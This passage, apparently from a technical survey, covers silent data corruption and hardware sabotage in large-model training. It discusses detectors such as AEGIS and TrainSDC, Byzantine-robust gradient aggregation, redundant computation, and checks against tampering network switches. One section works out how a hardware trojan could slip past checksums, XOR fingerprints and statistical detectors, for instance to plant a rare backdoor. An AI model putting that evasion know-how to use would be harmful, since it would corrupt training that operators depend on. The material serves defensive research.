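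In the first experiment, researchers reset each faulty machine's weights to the correct values after every step. The largest gradient error on any machine was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. In a second experiment, they let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps of training a model with about 8 billion parameters. The loss on every faulty machine stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones. One machine showed no difference for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly.

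The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though the machines made errors at very different rates. In a separate test, the worst machine got about 2.9% of the values in the attention output wrong, while several others got fewer than one in a hundred million wrong. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors only start the drift, and that the shape of the loss function determines its speed.

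Drifting weights do not necessarily make a model worse. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on question-answering tasks, most of the models from faulty machines scored about as well as the one from the healthy machine. But one faulty machine produced a model that scored 0% on CosmosQA, a reading test, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine. Its loss had spiked near the end of training. Other machines had similar spikes earlier, and their models recovered. Monitoring the loss would have revealed these spikes, but errors may have been affecting the weights long before the first one.

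Close monitoring can also change how often a defect causes errors. One machine produced very few errors over 4,000 steps when the researchers compared its results after every stage of every layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. They think the frequent comparisons left the chip idle more often and so made the fault less likely to appear.

### Detecting harmful weight updates

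Altenbernd and colleagues accept that many errors are harmless and try to detect only those that damage the model. Their detector calculates the root mean square of the optimiser's changes to each group of weights and takes the largest result, R. When they injected faults into the backward pass, R spiked immediately and the loss rose gradually afterwards.

The detector raises an alarm if

change in R > μ/(α√g),

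where μ is the average change in R early in training, α is a sensitivity setting, and g is the increase in the gradient norm since the previous step. With α = 0.05, if the gradient norm rises by 1, R has to change by more than 20 times the average. If the norm rises by 100, twice the average is enough. After an alarm, the software repeats the step.

An infinite gradient norm also raises an alarm, because it can waste the work of every chip. Training software usually limits the gradient norm by dividing all gradients by a common factor when the norm is too large. If one corrupted gradient makes the norm infinite, this division turns every gradient into zero. The optimiser then moves the weights using only its running average of earlier gradients.

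The table shows the final loss in tests with a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps.

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults with detection and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. The detector added about 1% to the running time and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs.

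These tests favoured the detector. The researchers used a single GPU, injected faults only into the two matrix products where faults had done the most damage, and switched the faults off while repeating a step. They measured the detection rate only on the smallest model, where a higher sensitivity caught more faults but also caused more unnecessary repetitions. They do not count every missed fault as a failure, because many faults have no visible effect on training. That makes sense if the goal is to protect the model, but an operator who wants to find defective chips also needs to detect faults that do no visible harm.

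### AEGIS: checking first and confirming later

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that looks for wrong calculations directly. Its design relies on the fact that a defective GPU often makes errors only some of the time. On one such GPU, the researchers ran a small training program 50 times with identical settings, and the loss diverged in only one run. They then repeated one of the program's matrix products 920,000 times and found three wrong results: a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. Changing the scale of the inputs could make the errors disappear.

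A GPU like this can easily pass a test before training. But if it makes an error during training, repeating the same calculation on the same GPU will usually give the correct answer and reveal the error. AEGIS therefore works in four steps:

1. The GPU computes checksums for a sample of its operations during training. It also computes short fingerprints of activations that the training software will recompute anyway.
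2. If the two versions of a checksum differ by more than the tolerance, the GPU saves the data it needs to repeat part of the calculation.
3. The GPU repeats that part later, while it is waiting for data from other GPUs, and compares the results bit for bit. It also compares the fingerprints.
4. If either comparison fails, AEGIS reports the GPU. The operator can then remove it and continue from an earlier copy of the weights.

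The delayed replay needs little memory. For a product C = AB in the forward pass, AEGIS saves only the row of A with the largest mismatch and the matching row of C, because B consists of weights that are still in memory. When the product computes a weight gradient, both inputs are temporary, so AEGIS uses row and column checksums to find the most suspicious entry of C and saves it with the row of A and column of B that produce it.

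The tolerance can be tight because the replay filters out false alarms caused by rounding. AEGIS raises the tolerance after each alarm, for instance by doubling it, and gradually lowers it when no more alarms occur.

Like *V-ABFT*, AEGIS adds up float32 results inside the matrix unit before the chip rounds them to bfloat16. In tests with injected errors, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums of the rounded results to detect it as reliably. In live training, every confirmed detection by checksum came from the float32 version.

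### The attention identity

For attention, AEGIS uses an invariant that needs no extra matrix product. Let P be the matrix of probabilities from the softmax, so that the attention output is O = PV. Let dO and dV be the gradients of the loss with respect to O and V. The backward pass computes dV = PᵀdO. With e again a column of ones, the invariant follows in three steps:

1. Every row of P adds up to one, so Pe = e.
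2. Transposing both sides gives eᵀPᵀ = eᵀ.
3. Therefore eᵀdV = eᵀPᵀdO = eᵀdO.

In other words, each column of dV has the same sum as the matching column of dO.

Suppose there are two tokens, P has rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75), and dO has a single column with entries 2 and 4, which add up to 6. The first entry of dV is 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3, and the second is 0 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3. The table shows what happens if a fault changes the second row of P.

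| Second row of P | Entries of dV | Sum of dV | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75 (correct) | 3, 3 | 6 | Passes |
| 0.5, 1.5 | 4, 6 | 10 | Caught |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 5, 1 | 6 | Missed |

The check misses wrong probabilities if they still add up to one. This is less of a problem in FlashAttention, a widely used attention program, because it recomputes the probability matrix P in the backward pass instead of storing it. To do this, it recomputes the scores and divides their exponentials by the totals saved in the forward pass. If a score is wrong in only one of the two passes, the exponentials usually no longer match the saved total, so the row of P does not add up to one and the check catches the error.

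Some errors in these earlier steps do not break the identity, although Lei and colleagues claim that any error would. If a fault swaps two scores within a row during the backward pass, the exponentials still add up to the same total. If a fault causes the same error in both passes, the saved total matches the wrong scores.

### Fingerprints of recomputed activations

AEGIS makes its fingerprints with XOR, which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. It XORs the bit patterns of all the numbers in an output into one short code, so flipping a single bit in any number flips one bit of the code.

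The GPU fingerprints activations in the forward pass and again when it recomputes them in the backward pass. If the fingerprints differ, one of the two calculations went wrong. The check works for normalisation and other nonlinear steps that matrix checksums do not cover. It adds little computation because the training software already computes these activations twice. AEGIS fingerprints only the last output in each chain of recomputed steps, since an error earlier in the chain will normally change that output too.

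### Results from 35 million GPU-hours

ByteDance used AEGIS during 35 million GPU-hours of live training and found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as an undefined loss.

Fingerprints detected twelve of the incidents, while checksums and related warnings detected six. AEGIS computed checksums for only a small sample of operations to save time, so these counts don't show that fingerprints are better. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second half, probably because the operator had removed faulty GPUs by then.

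| Setting | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Live training on about 10,000 GPUs, with sampled checksums | 0.86% |
| Tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, with all row checksums | 1.6% on average, 2.1% at most |
| Tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, with all row and column checksums | 2.4% on average, 2.6% at most |

In one incident, the GPU stored a number in memory during the forward pass and read it back in the backward pass with one bit flipped. The fingerprints revealed the error, which the memory's error-correcting code had not reported.

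The researchers also tested eight machines that had previously corrupted data, training on each one ten times. AEGIS detected all eight, while the GPU vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, detected two. The faults were in matrix products, attention, normalisation and memory, and no single check in AEGIS found all of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor's tests because all eight machines had passed strict offline tests before they entered the cluster, which excluded the defects that such tests find most easily. An earlier ByteDance study put the detection rate of the vendor's tests at about 70%.

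AEGIS missed at least one faulty GPU that other methods found, because the error occurred outside the transformer layers, where AEGIS has no checks. It may have missed others that nobody has noticed. AEGIS confirms an error only if two calculations on the same GPU differ, so it cannot confirm a defect that always gives the same wrong answer, like the one in core 59. Lei and colleagues report that every incident they observed was non-deterministic, but AEGIS could hardly have confirmed a deterministic one.

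A separate warning system partly fills this gap by comparing checksum mismatches between GPUs that perform the same operation on different data. If one GPU's mismatch is, for example, a million times larger than the 90th percentile, AEGIS issues a warning without a replay. Of the 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and 6 came from one suspicious GPU whose fault the offline tests could not reproduce. Three others occurred early in training on different GPUs and were probably false alarms.

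### TrainSDC: checking, monitoring and limiting damage

In TrainSDC, Xia and colleagues compare two 64-bit fingerprints of the original Q and K with those of the recomputed Q and K. One fingerprint is a plain XOR, and the other mixes each number with its position first, so that swapping two numbers changes the result.

TrainSDC uses a statistical check for the rest of the forward pass. In only four layers, it measures how much the typical size of the data changes across the attention stage and across the feed-forward stage, then compares each GPU's figure with the median of the others and with recent history. If either check raises an alarm, the software repeats the whole step before it updates the weights.

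TrainSDC has no detector for the backward pass, but it reduces the damage that a flipped bit can do there. A bfloat16 number stores its scale as an eight-bit code. Flipping a 0 in this code to a 1 makes the number larger, and the reverse makes it smaller. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has the code 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left, a 0, multiplies the gradient by 65,536.

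TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same amount. The gradient in the example becomes 2⁻⁵ and its code becomes 01111010. Flipping the fourth bit now divides the gradient by 65,536, which does much less harm. The software divides by 2¹⁵ again before it updates the weights. (The first bit is still 0, so flipping it would still produce an enormous number.)

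The researchers tested TrainSDC on two small language models, using six A100 GPUs. Recall is the share of faults detected, and each recall figure in the table is based on 403 faults in the forward pass.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, 10 corrupted values per fault | 43% | 41% |
| Recall, 1,000 corrupted values | 84% | 69% |
| Recall, 100,000 corrupted values | 86% | 78% |
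| False alarms in 814 fault-free steps | 1 | 0 |
| Overhead | 1.65% | 6.76% |

TrainSDC caught every fault on the path to Q and K. About 29% of the faults it missed were in the attention scores or probabilities, where it missed as many faults that corrupted 100,000 values as faults that corrupted 10.

Despite these misses, the final loss stayed within 0.001 of the fault-free result on both models. Without protection, faults of 10 values raised the final loss by about 0.02, and faults of 100,000 values made training break down. For the smaller faults, scaling the gradients provided most of the benefit. On Llama, scaling alone reduced the increase in loss from 0.017 to 0.0003. TrainSDC can therefore protect a model well even when it detects fewer than half of the faults, but it is less useful for finding the chips that cause them.

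The results apply only to transient faults. Xia and colleagues assume that a fault will not affect both calculations of Q and K in the same way, and they switched off the injected faults when repeating a step. A permanent defect could affect both calculations in the same way and still be present when the step is repeated.

### What an adversary who knows the checks could do

The designers of these systems had random faults in mind, and none of them tested sabotage. What follows is analysis, not experimental evidence.

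Many deliberate errors can pass statistical checks. The gradients (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−3, 4) all have a norm of 5, so an adversary can change a gradient's direction without changing its norm. In the formula used by Altenbernd and colleagues, g is zero if the gradient norm does not rise. This makes the threshold infinite, so the detector can't raise an alarm however far the weights move. TrainSDC's size comparison has a similar weakness, because swapping numbers or reversing their signs does not change their typical size.

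The attention identity is a public linear relation, so it does not detect changes within a column of dV that cancel each other out. Any fixed checksum has this gap, including those AEGIS uses for matrix products.

An XOR fingerprint is just as easy to evade. A trojan can flip the same bit in two numbers, or swap two numbers, without changing the fingerprint. TrainSDC's second fingerprint would reveal a simple swap, but an adversary can still cancel more complicated changes. If the adversary picks 129 numbers and one possible change to each, then by linear algebra, some combination of those changes must leave all 128 bits of the two fingerprints unchanged. Finding that combination requires reading the current values and solving a system of equations, which is probably too much for a small hidden circuit.

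A trojan that responds to particular data does not need any of these tricks, because it is triggered in both calculations and their fingerprints match. In AEGIS, a large error of this kind could also weaken later checks. The checksum would raise an alarm, but the replay would return the same wrong row, so AEGIS would treat the mismatch as rounding and keep the higher tolerance for a while. The comparison between GPUs might still produce a warning if the mismatch were large enough.

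Replaying the calculation on a different chip would remove much of this weakness. Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare machine to repeat one worker's calculation at each step and compare the gradients. AEGIS could make a similar check with far less computation, because it saves so little data. For the product with W₅ in the first section, one row of the input and one row of the output take up about 80 KB in bfloat16, and another GPU with the same weights could repeat that row in well under a millisecond. If the trojan might be in every GPU of that design, the operator would need to use another vendor's chip or a trusted processor, give it a current copy of the weights, and allow for rounding differences. The operator would also have to replay some rows chosen at random, because AEGIS replays a matrix product only after its checksum fails, and balanced errors never make a checksum fail.

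## Robust gradient aggregation against compromised chips and network devices

If a wrong gradient passes the checks on its own chip, the all-reduce adds it to the total and sends the corrupted total to every copy of the model. Robust aggregation replaces the plain sum with a rule that limits how far any one worker can move the result. A worker here is a chip or group of chips that contributes one gradient. Researchers designed these rules for Byzantine workers, which may send any value, including one chosen to do harm.

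### One worker among five

Suppose five workers compute the gradient for one weight. Four are honest and get 3, 4, 5 and 8, which average 5. If the fifth sends x, the mean is (20 + x)/5, so the fifth worker can set the mean to any value. For instance, sending −520 makes the mean −100.

Three common rules prevent this:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately.
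- The trimmed mean discards the b largest and b smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, where b is the number of bad workers the operator wants to tolerate.
- Krum keeps the whole gradient of one worker. For each of the n workers, it adds up the squared distances to the n − b − 2 nearest other gradients, and it selects the worker with the lowest total.

| The fifth worker sends | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
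|---|---|---|---|---|
| −520 | −100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 480 | 100 | 5 | 5.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

An extreme value such as −520 hardly affects the three rules, but the last row shows that Krum's result is further from the honest average when the fifth worker instead copies the lowest honest value.

All these rules need an honest majority. If three of the five workers send −520, the median is −520, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone which group is honest. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the usual guarantee is impossible in general once half of the workers are bad.

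### Attacks within the honest spread

Honest gradients differ because each worker processes a different batch of data, and an attacker can keep malicious changes within this normal variation. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, the bad workers estimate the average and spread of the honest values, then all send the same value, shifted slightly from the average. Trimming may not remove this value, and Krum may even select it because the bad gradients lie close together. The small shifts add up because they have the same direction at every step, whereas the noise in honest gradients mostly averages out.

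Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, tested this attack and several others on an image classifier trained by 16 workers, seven of them malicious. Two kinds of median and a rule called centred clipping, all run on a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks. Training with the coordinate-wise median did not converge even when every worker was honest.

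Momentum makes a constant shift easier to detect. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, updated as m ← βm + (1 − β)g. If the noise is independent from step to step and the weights change slowly, averaging multiplies the standard deviation of the honest values by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) but leaves a constant shift unchanged. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 23% of its original value, so a shift that was one standard deviation is now 4.4 standard deviations. With β = 0.99, it is 14.

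Variance reduction also shrinks the noise. At most steps, a worker computes the gradient of the same batch at the old and new weights and sends only the difference. The weights move little in one step, so honest workers' differences are small, and the server can clip anything larger. In *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, Malinovskii (2026) proves that clipping these differences gives robustness even when only some workers take part in each round. However, Gorbunov and colleagues note that variance-reduced methods converge slowly in deep learning.

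The "A Little Is Enough" attack would be hard to carry out with a hardware trojan, because the trojan's circuit does not normally have access to other workers' gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues left the attack out of their test on a language model because it requires an extra all-reduce among the attackers at every step.

### The error that remains under the best rule

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes the quality of an aggregation rule by a number κ. The squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest gradients is at most κ times those gradients' average squared distance from it. With b bad workers out of n, no rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b).

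| Share of bad workers | Lowest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.125 |
| 25% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 2 |
| 49% | 24.5 |

Ruan and colleagues measure the remaining error by the average squared size of the true gradient, which would be zero at a point where no small change of the weights reduces the loss. Let σ² be the noise from using small batches, and let G² measure how much the workers' gradients differ because they hold different data. After many steps without momentum, the error is at most on the order of

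(κσ² + κG²)/(1 − κB²),

where B describes how far the differences between workers grow with the gradient itself. Momentum removes the term with σ² but not the one with G².

They also prove lower bounds of the same form, so the formula cannot be improved if it must hold for every rule with a given κ. The proofs use a rule built to perform as badly as its κ permits, and a median may do better. But a 2023 result that they cite shows that when B is zero, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of G² × b/(n − 2b). Even the best rule leaves an error if the workers hold different data, because a bad worker can imitate an honest one whose data are unusual.

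Their experiments on small image classifiers with 17 workers are consistent with this. Momentum brought the result close to that of plain averaging when the workers held similar data but used batches of a single image. It made almost no difference when they held very different data and used larger batches, and a gap from plain averaging remained even with no bad workers.

This helps in a data centre, where every worker can draw batches from the same shuffled dataset, so G is close to zero. The method needs more memory than ordinary training, because each worker needs its own running average, whereas ordinary training keeps one for the combined gradient. The theorem also doesn't determine which low-loss model training reaches, and a backdoor that affects only rare inputs might barely change the loss or its gradient.

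Boudou and colleagues compare how Byzantine workers and data poisoning affect how well the trained model works on new data. In data poisoning, bad workers follow the algorithm correctly but start from corrupted data. They measure the largest change in the loss on any example when one honest training example is replaced. When b of n workers are bad and the aggregation rule averages the n − b gradients that agree best, poisoning adds a term on the order of b/(n − b) to this change, while Byzantine workers can add one on the order of √(b/(n − 2b)). With 7 bad workers out of 15, these expressions equal about 0.9 and 2.6.

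The difference arises because Byzantine workers can watch every message and change their behaviour when a single honest example changes. The proof covers only cases where at least a third of the workers are bad. With fewer bad workers, the Byzantine attack still did more harm in simulations, but nobody has proved that the gap grows in the same way.

Boudou and colleagues suggest making each worker prove that it computed its update from data it committed to in advance. A bad worker could then do nothing worse than poison its data. Freivalds' check and re-execution on a trusted chip serve a similar purpose.

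### Computing each gradient several times

An operator can also expose a wrong gradient by giving the same batch to several workers. *DRACO* (2018) uses this redundancy to recover the exact sum of the gradients even when s bad workers send arbitrary values. In the simplest arrangement, all the workers in a group compute the same gradient, and the system accepts the value that most of them send. All s bad workers may be in one group, so a group needs 2s + 1 members to guarantee the right answer. With s + 1 members, at least one sends the correct gradient, so a wrong one always causes a disagreement.

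| Bad workers, s | Computation to expose every error | Computation to correct every error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 3 times | 5 times |
| 5 | 6 times | 11 times |
| 16 | 17 times | 33 times |

The last row is for 16 faulty GPUs, the number that Meta's rate implies for a cluster of 16,000. Guarding against that many would require 33 times the work, which no operator would accept.

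A weaker guarantee requires much less redundancy. DETOX, a 2019 successor to DRACO, takes a majority vote within small groups of workers and then applies a robust aggregation rule to the winning gradients. If 1% of workers are bad and the operator forms groups of three at random, bad workers hold a majority in about 0.03% of groups, which a median can easily tolerate. This still triples the computation, and the vote is simplest if honest workers' results match bit for bit.

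In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025) replace the vote with a robust aggregation rule. Each worker computes gradients for several overlapping portions of the data and sends one weighted sum. The overlap brings honest workers' sums closer together, which makes them easier to separate from bad ones. They prove that the remaining error falls as the overlap increases. They list hardware supply-chain backdoors among the threats, but their method helps most when workers' data have different distributions, which a data centre can avoid by shuffling.

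Gorbunov and colleagues recompute only a random sample of the gradients. At each step, a few workers act as validators and recompute another worker's gradient instead of computing a new one. Every worker publishes a hash of its gradient before the workers jointly choose the validators at random. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the others repeat the calculation too. They ban the accused worker if the report is right and the validator if it is wrong.

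With two validators among 16 workers, checking took an eighth of the computation. In this setup, training recovered from every attack tested, even with seven malicious workers, and the system usually banned all seven within 150 steps. Those workers attacked repeatedly, whereas a trojan that fires at a single step would have only about a one in eight chance of being checked.

The banning rule also fails if most chips contain the same trojan. Suppose one validator uses another vendor's chip and correctly reports that a gradient is wrong. When the other workers repeat the calculation, the trojan activates on the same data in all of their chips, so they get the published hash and ban the validator, the only worker without the trojan.

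### Robust rules in a data centre

Most work on Byzantine training is designed for volunteers' computers or phones, each with its own owner. A data centre differs in three ways. First, all its chips may have the same design. If every chip contains the same trojan and it fires everywhere at once, for example after a certain number of operations, the assumption of an honest majority fails. A trojan triggered by a pattern in the weights would have the same effect, because every copy of the model has the same weights. A trigger in the training data is less dangerous, because each worker processes different data. The trojan might then fire in only one worker, and taking the median of the workers' gradients would limit the damage.

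The second difference is that a large model does not fit on one chip. Each copy is split across many chips that exchange activations during the forward and backward passes, so an error on one chip can spread to the gradients of all the others. If a fraction p of chips is bad and each copy uses g chips, the fraction of copies with at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − p)ᵍ.

| Chips per copy | Affected copies if 1 chip in 1,000 is bad | Affected copies if 1 chip in 100 is bad |
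|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 47% |
| 128 | 12% | 72% |
| 512 | 40% | 99.4% |

If each copy runs on 128 chips and one chip in 100 is bad, honest copies are no longer the majority. This assumes that all the bad chips produce errors at the same step, which is unlikely for defects but possible for a trojan triggered by a counter.

Checks between the chips that run one copy of a model can catch errors before they spread. *SENTINEL* (2026) places such checks between the stages of a split model. In one test, 128 workers, 37.5% of them malicious, trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The attacks disrupted training when there were no checks, but with checks the system banned enough malicious workers to keep the loss on course. It missed many others whose attacks were too weak to disrupt training, and it might miss a trojan meant to plant a rare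 behaviour for the same reason.

The third difference is the all-reduce. In the common ring version, each chip adds its numbers to a running total and passes the total on, so no chip holds all the individual values that a median needs. Gorbunov and colleagues use a butterfly all-reduce instead. The first worker collects the first part of every gradient, the second worker collects the second part, and so on. Each worker applies the robust rule to its part and sends out the result. Each worker handles about as much data as in an ordinary all-reduce.

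A median can also be computed from sums alone. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, point out that robust rules have to compare individual contributions, while privacy methods hide them. In their method, each worker sends 1 if its number is at most a trial value p and 0 otherwise. If the workers' numbers are −520, 3, 4, 5 and 8, the sum is 2 for p = 3 and 3 for p = 4, so the median is 4. Halving the range of p after each trial finds the median quickly.

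*GISKARD* targets networks of up to a million participants, of which fewer than a quarter may be bad. An all-reduce could add up the counts in the same way, but the network would carry 160 bits per weight instead of 16, because finding a median to 16-bit precision takes 16 rounds and counts of up to 1,000 workers need 10 bits each. Something would also have to ensure that every worker sends only 0 or 1.

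### Compromised network cards and switches

Even if every chip computes the right gradient, a network card or switch can change it in transit. Accidental changes appear to be rare, since Lei and colleagues reported no corruption caused by communication in their 35 million GPU-hours of training, but this offers little reassurance about deliberate ones.

If the network only forwards data, authentication solves most of the problem. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver, who has the same key, recomputes it. A switch without the key cannot change the message and produce a matching tag. The processor or the GPU must compute the tag, because a compromised network card with the key could forge one. Naser, Wu and colleagues (2020) built *CryptMPI*, a communication library that protects both privacy and integrity. They warn that encryption can add very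 significant overhead because data-centre networks are so fast.

Senders' authentication tags don't protect gradients when the network switch itself adds them up. In NVIDIA's SHARP, described in *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), InfiniBand switches intercept the gradients, add them in their own arithmetic units and send back the total. The total differs from every message that went in, so no sender's tag matches it. Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler (2023) note in *HEAR* that these devices can manipulate the data without the program detecting it. Giving every switch the keys would let it tag the total, but every switch would then have to be trusted.

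The operator could turn off in-network aggregation and add the gradients on the chips instead, but Chrapek and colleagues cite results in which adding inside the network cut delays by a factor of 3 to 18 and halved the traffic.

*HEAR* lets switches add encrypted numbers. Each worker adds a secret key to its number, and the receiver subtracts the sum of the keys from the total. Suppose two workers hold 3 and 4, their keys are 50 and 60, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. They send 53 and 64, the switch returns 17, and the receiver subtracts 10 (the last two digits of 50 + 60) to get 7. *HEAR* reaches about 80% of the network's normal throughput.

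Encryption of this kind keeps the gradients secret but does not ensure that their sum is correct. If the switch adds 5 to the encrypted total, it returns 22, and the receiver gets 12 instead of 7. The switch can shift the result by any amount it is able to add, without knowing the gradients or the keys.

### Checking the total with a random projection

A sum is linear, so a random vector can test it in much the same way as Freivalds' check tests a matrix product. Let gᵢ be the gradient of worker i, a list of d numbers, and let S be the total that the network returns. The check has four steps:

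1. Every worker keeps its own gradient and receives S. The workers compare hashes to make sure they all received the same S.
2. A trusted machine draws a random seed and sends it to the workers, which expand it into a random vector r of length d.
3. Each worker computes the projection r·gᵢ, the sum of the products of matching entries, and sends this single number to the trusted machine over an authenticated link that does no adding. One worker also sends r·S.
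4. The trusted machine tests whether r·S equals the sum of all the projections.

If the network is honest, S = g₁ + … + gₙ, and multiplying both sides by r gives

r·S = r·g₁ + … + r·gₙ.

If the total is wrong by E, the two sides differ by r·E. A nonzero E passes with probability 1/|F|, as in Freivalds' check with integers modulo a large prime |F|.

Suppose three workers hold (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4). The correct total is (6, 7), but the switch returns S = (7, 6). A plain checksum would miss the swap because the entries of both vectors add up to 13. With r = (2, 5), the workers' projections are 12, 11 and 24, which add up to 47, but r·S is 2 × 7 + 5 × 6 = 44, so the mismatch reveals the error.

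The projections need a separate route from the gradients. If each projection were attached to its gradient and the switch added both, the switch could count one worker twice or leave another out, and the summed gradients and projections would still match.

The check also has to run on the chips or their host processors because, according to *NET-SA* (2025), programmable switches cannot multiply or handle floating-point numbers. This limitation allows the comparison to be exact, since gradients have to be integers for such a switch to add them.

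Floating-point totals contain rounding error, so the check needs a tolerance, and one projection of the whole gradient is too coarse. Suppose rounding changes each of 8 billion entries by about 0.2%. The combined rounding error is then about as large as a change to one entry of 180 times the typical entry's size, so a switch could hide a change that large. With a separate projection for every million entries, a switch could hide a change of only about twice the typical size, but each worker sends 8,000 numbers instead of one.

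Two projections take about 4d operations per worker, compared with about 6dT for training on T tokens. Reading gᵢ and S from memory takes longer than this arithmetic. For a model with 8 billion weights in bfloat16, they take up 32 GB, which a GPU with a memory bandwidth of 3 TB/s reads in about 11 milliseconds. Training on 16,384 tokens at 800 teraFLOP/s takes about a second, so the overhead would be around 1%, plus the time to generate r. The worker also has to store gᵢ until the check is over, whereas many programs overwrite it with the total. Checking the gradient in smaller pieces as they arrive would reduce the extra memory.

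The closest published version is the test that Gorbunov and colleagues use to verify centred clipping. This rule looks for a value x such that the differences between the workers' values and x add up to zero after each difference is clipped to a maximum size of τ. If the workers' values are −520, 3, 4, 5 and 8 and τ = 2, then x = 4, because the clipped differences are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For whole gradients, each worker publishes the projection of its clipped difference onto a random direction, and the projections must add up to zero. The workers draw the direction only after the worker that computed x has published a hash of x. If τ is so large that nothing is clipped, x is the ordinary average and the test becomes the linear check above.

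In their system, each of n workers sends data on the order of d + n². With 125 copies of a model, n² is about 16,000, which is negligible next to billions of weights. When 16 machines trained a language model with no attackers, the full method raised the final loss by at most 1.3%. Nobody seems to have measured the plain linear check on a data-centre network with switches that add gradients, so the 1% above is an estimate.

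The check shows only that the network correctly added the gradients the workers sent. It cannot detect a wrong gradient from a compromised GPU, because the GPU would compute its projection from the same wrong numbers. If the check fails, the operator can discard the total, repeat the sum over authenticated links without using the switches for addition, and compare the totals of smaller groups of workers to find the device responsible.
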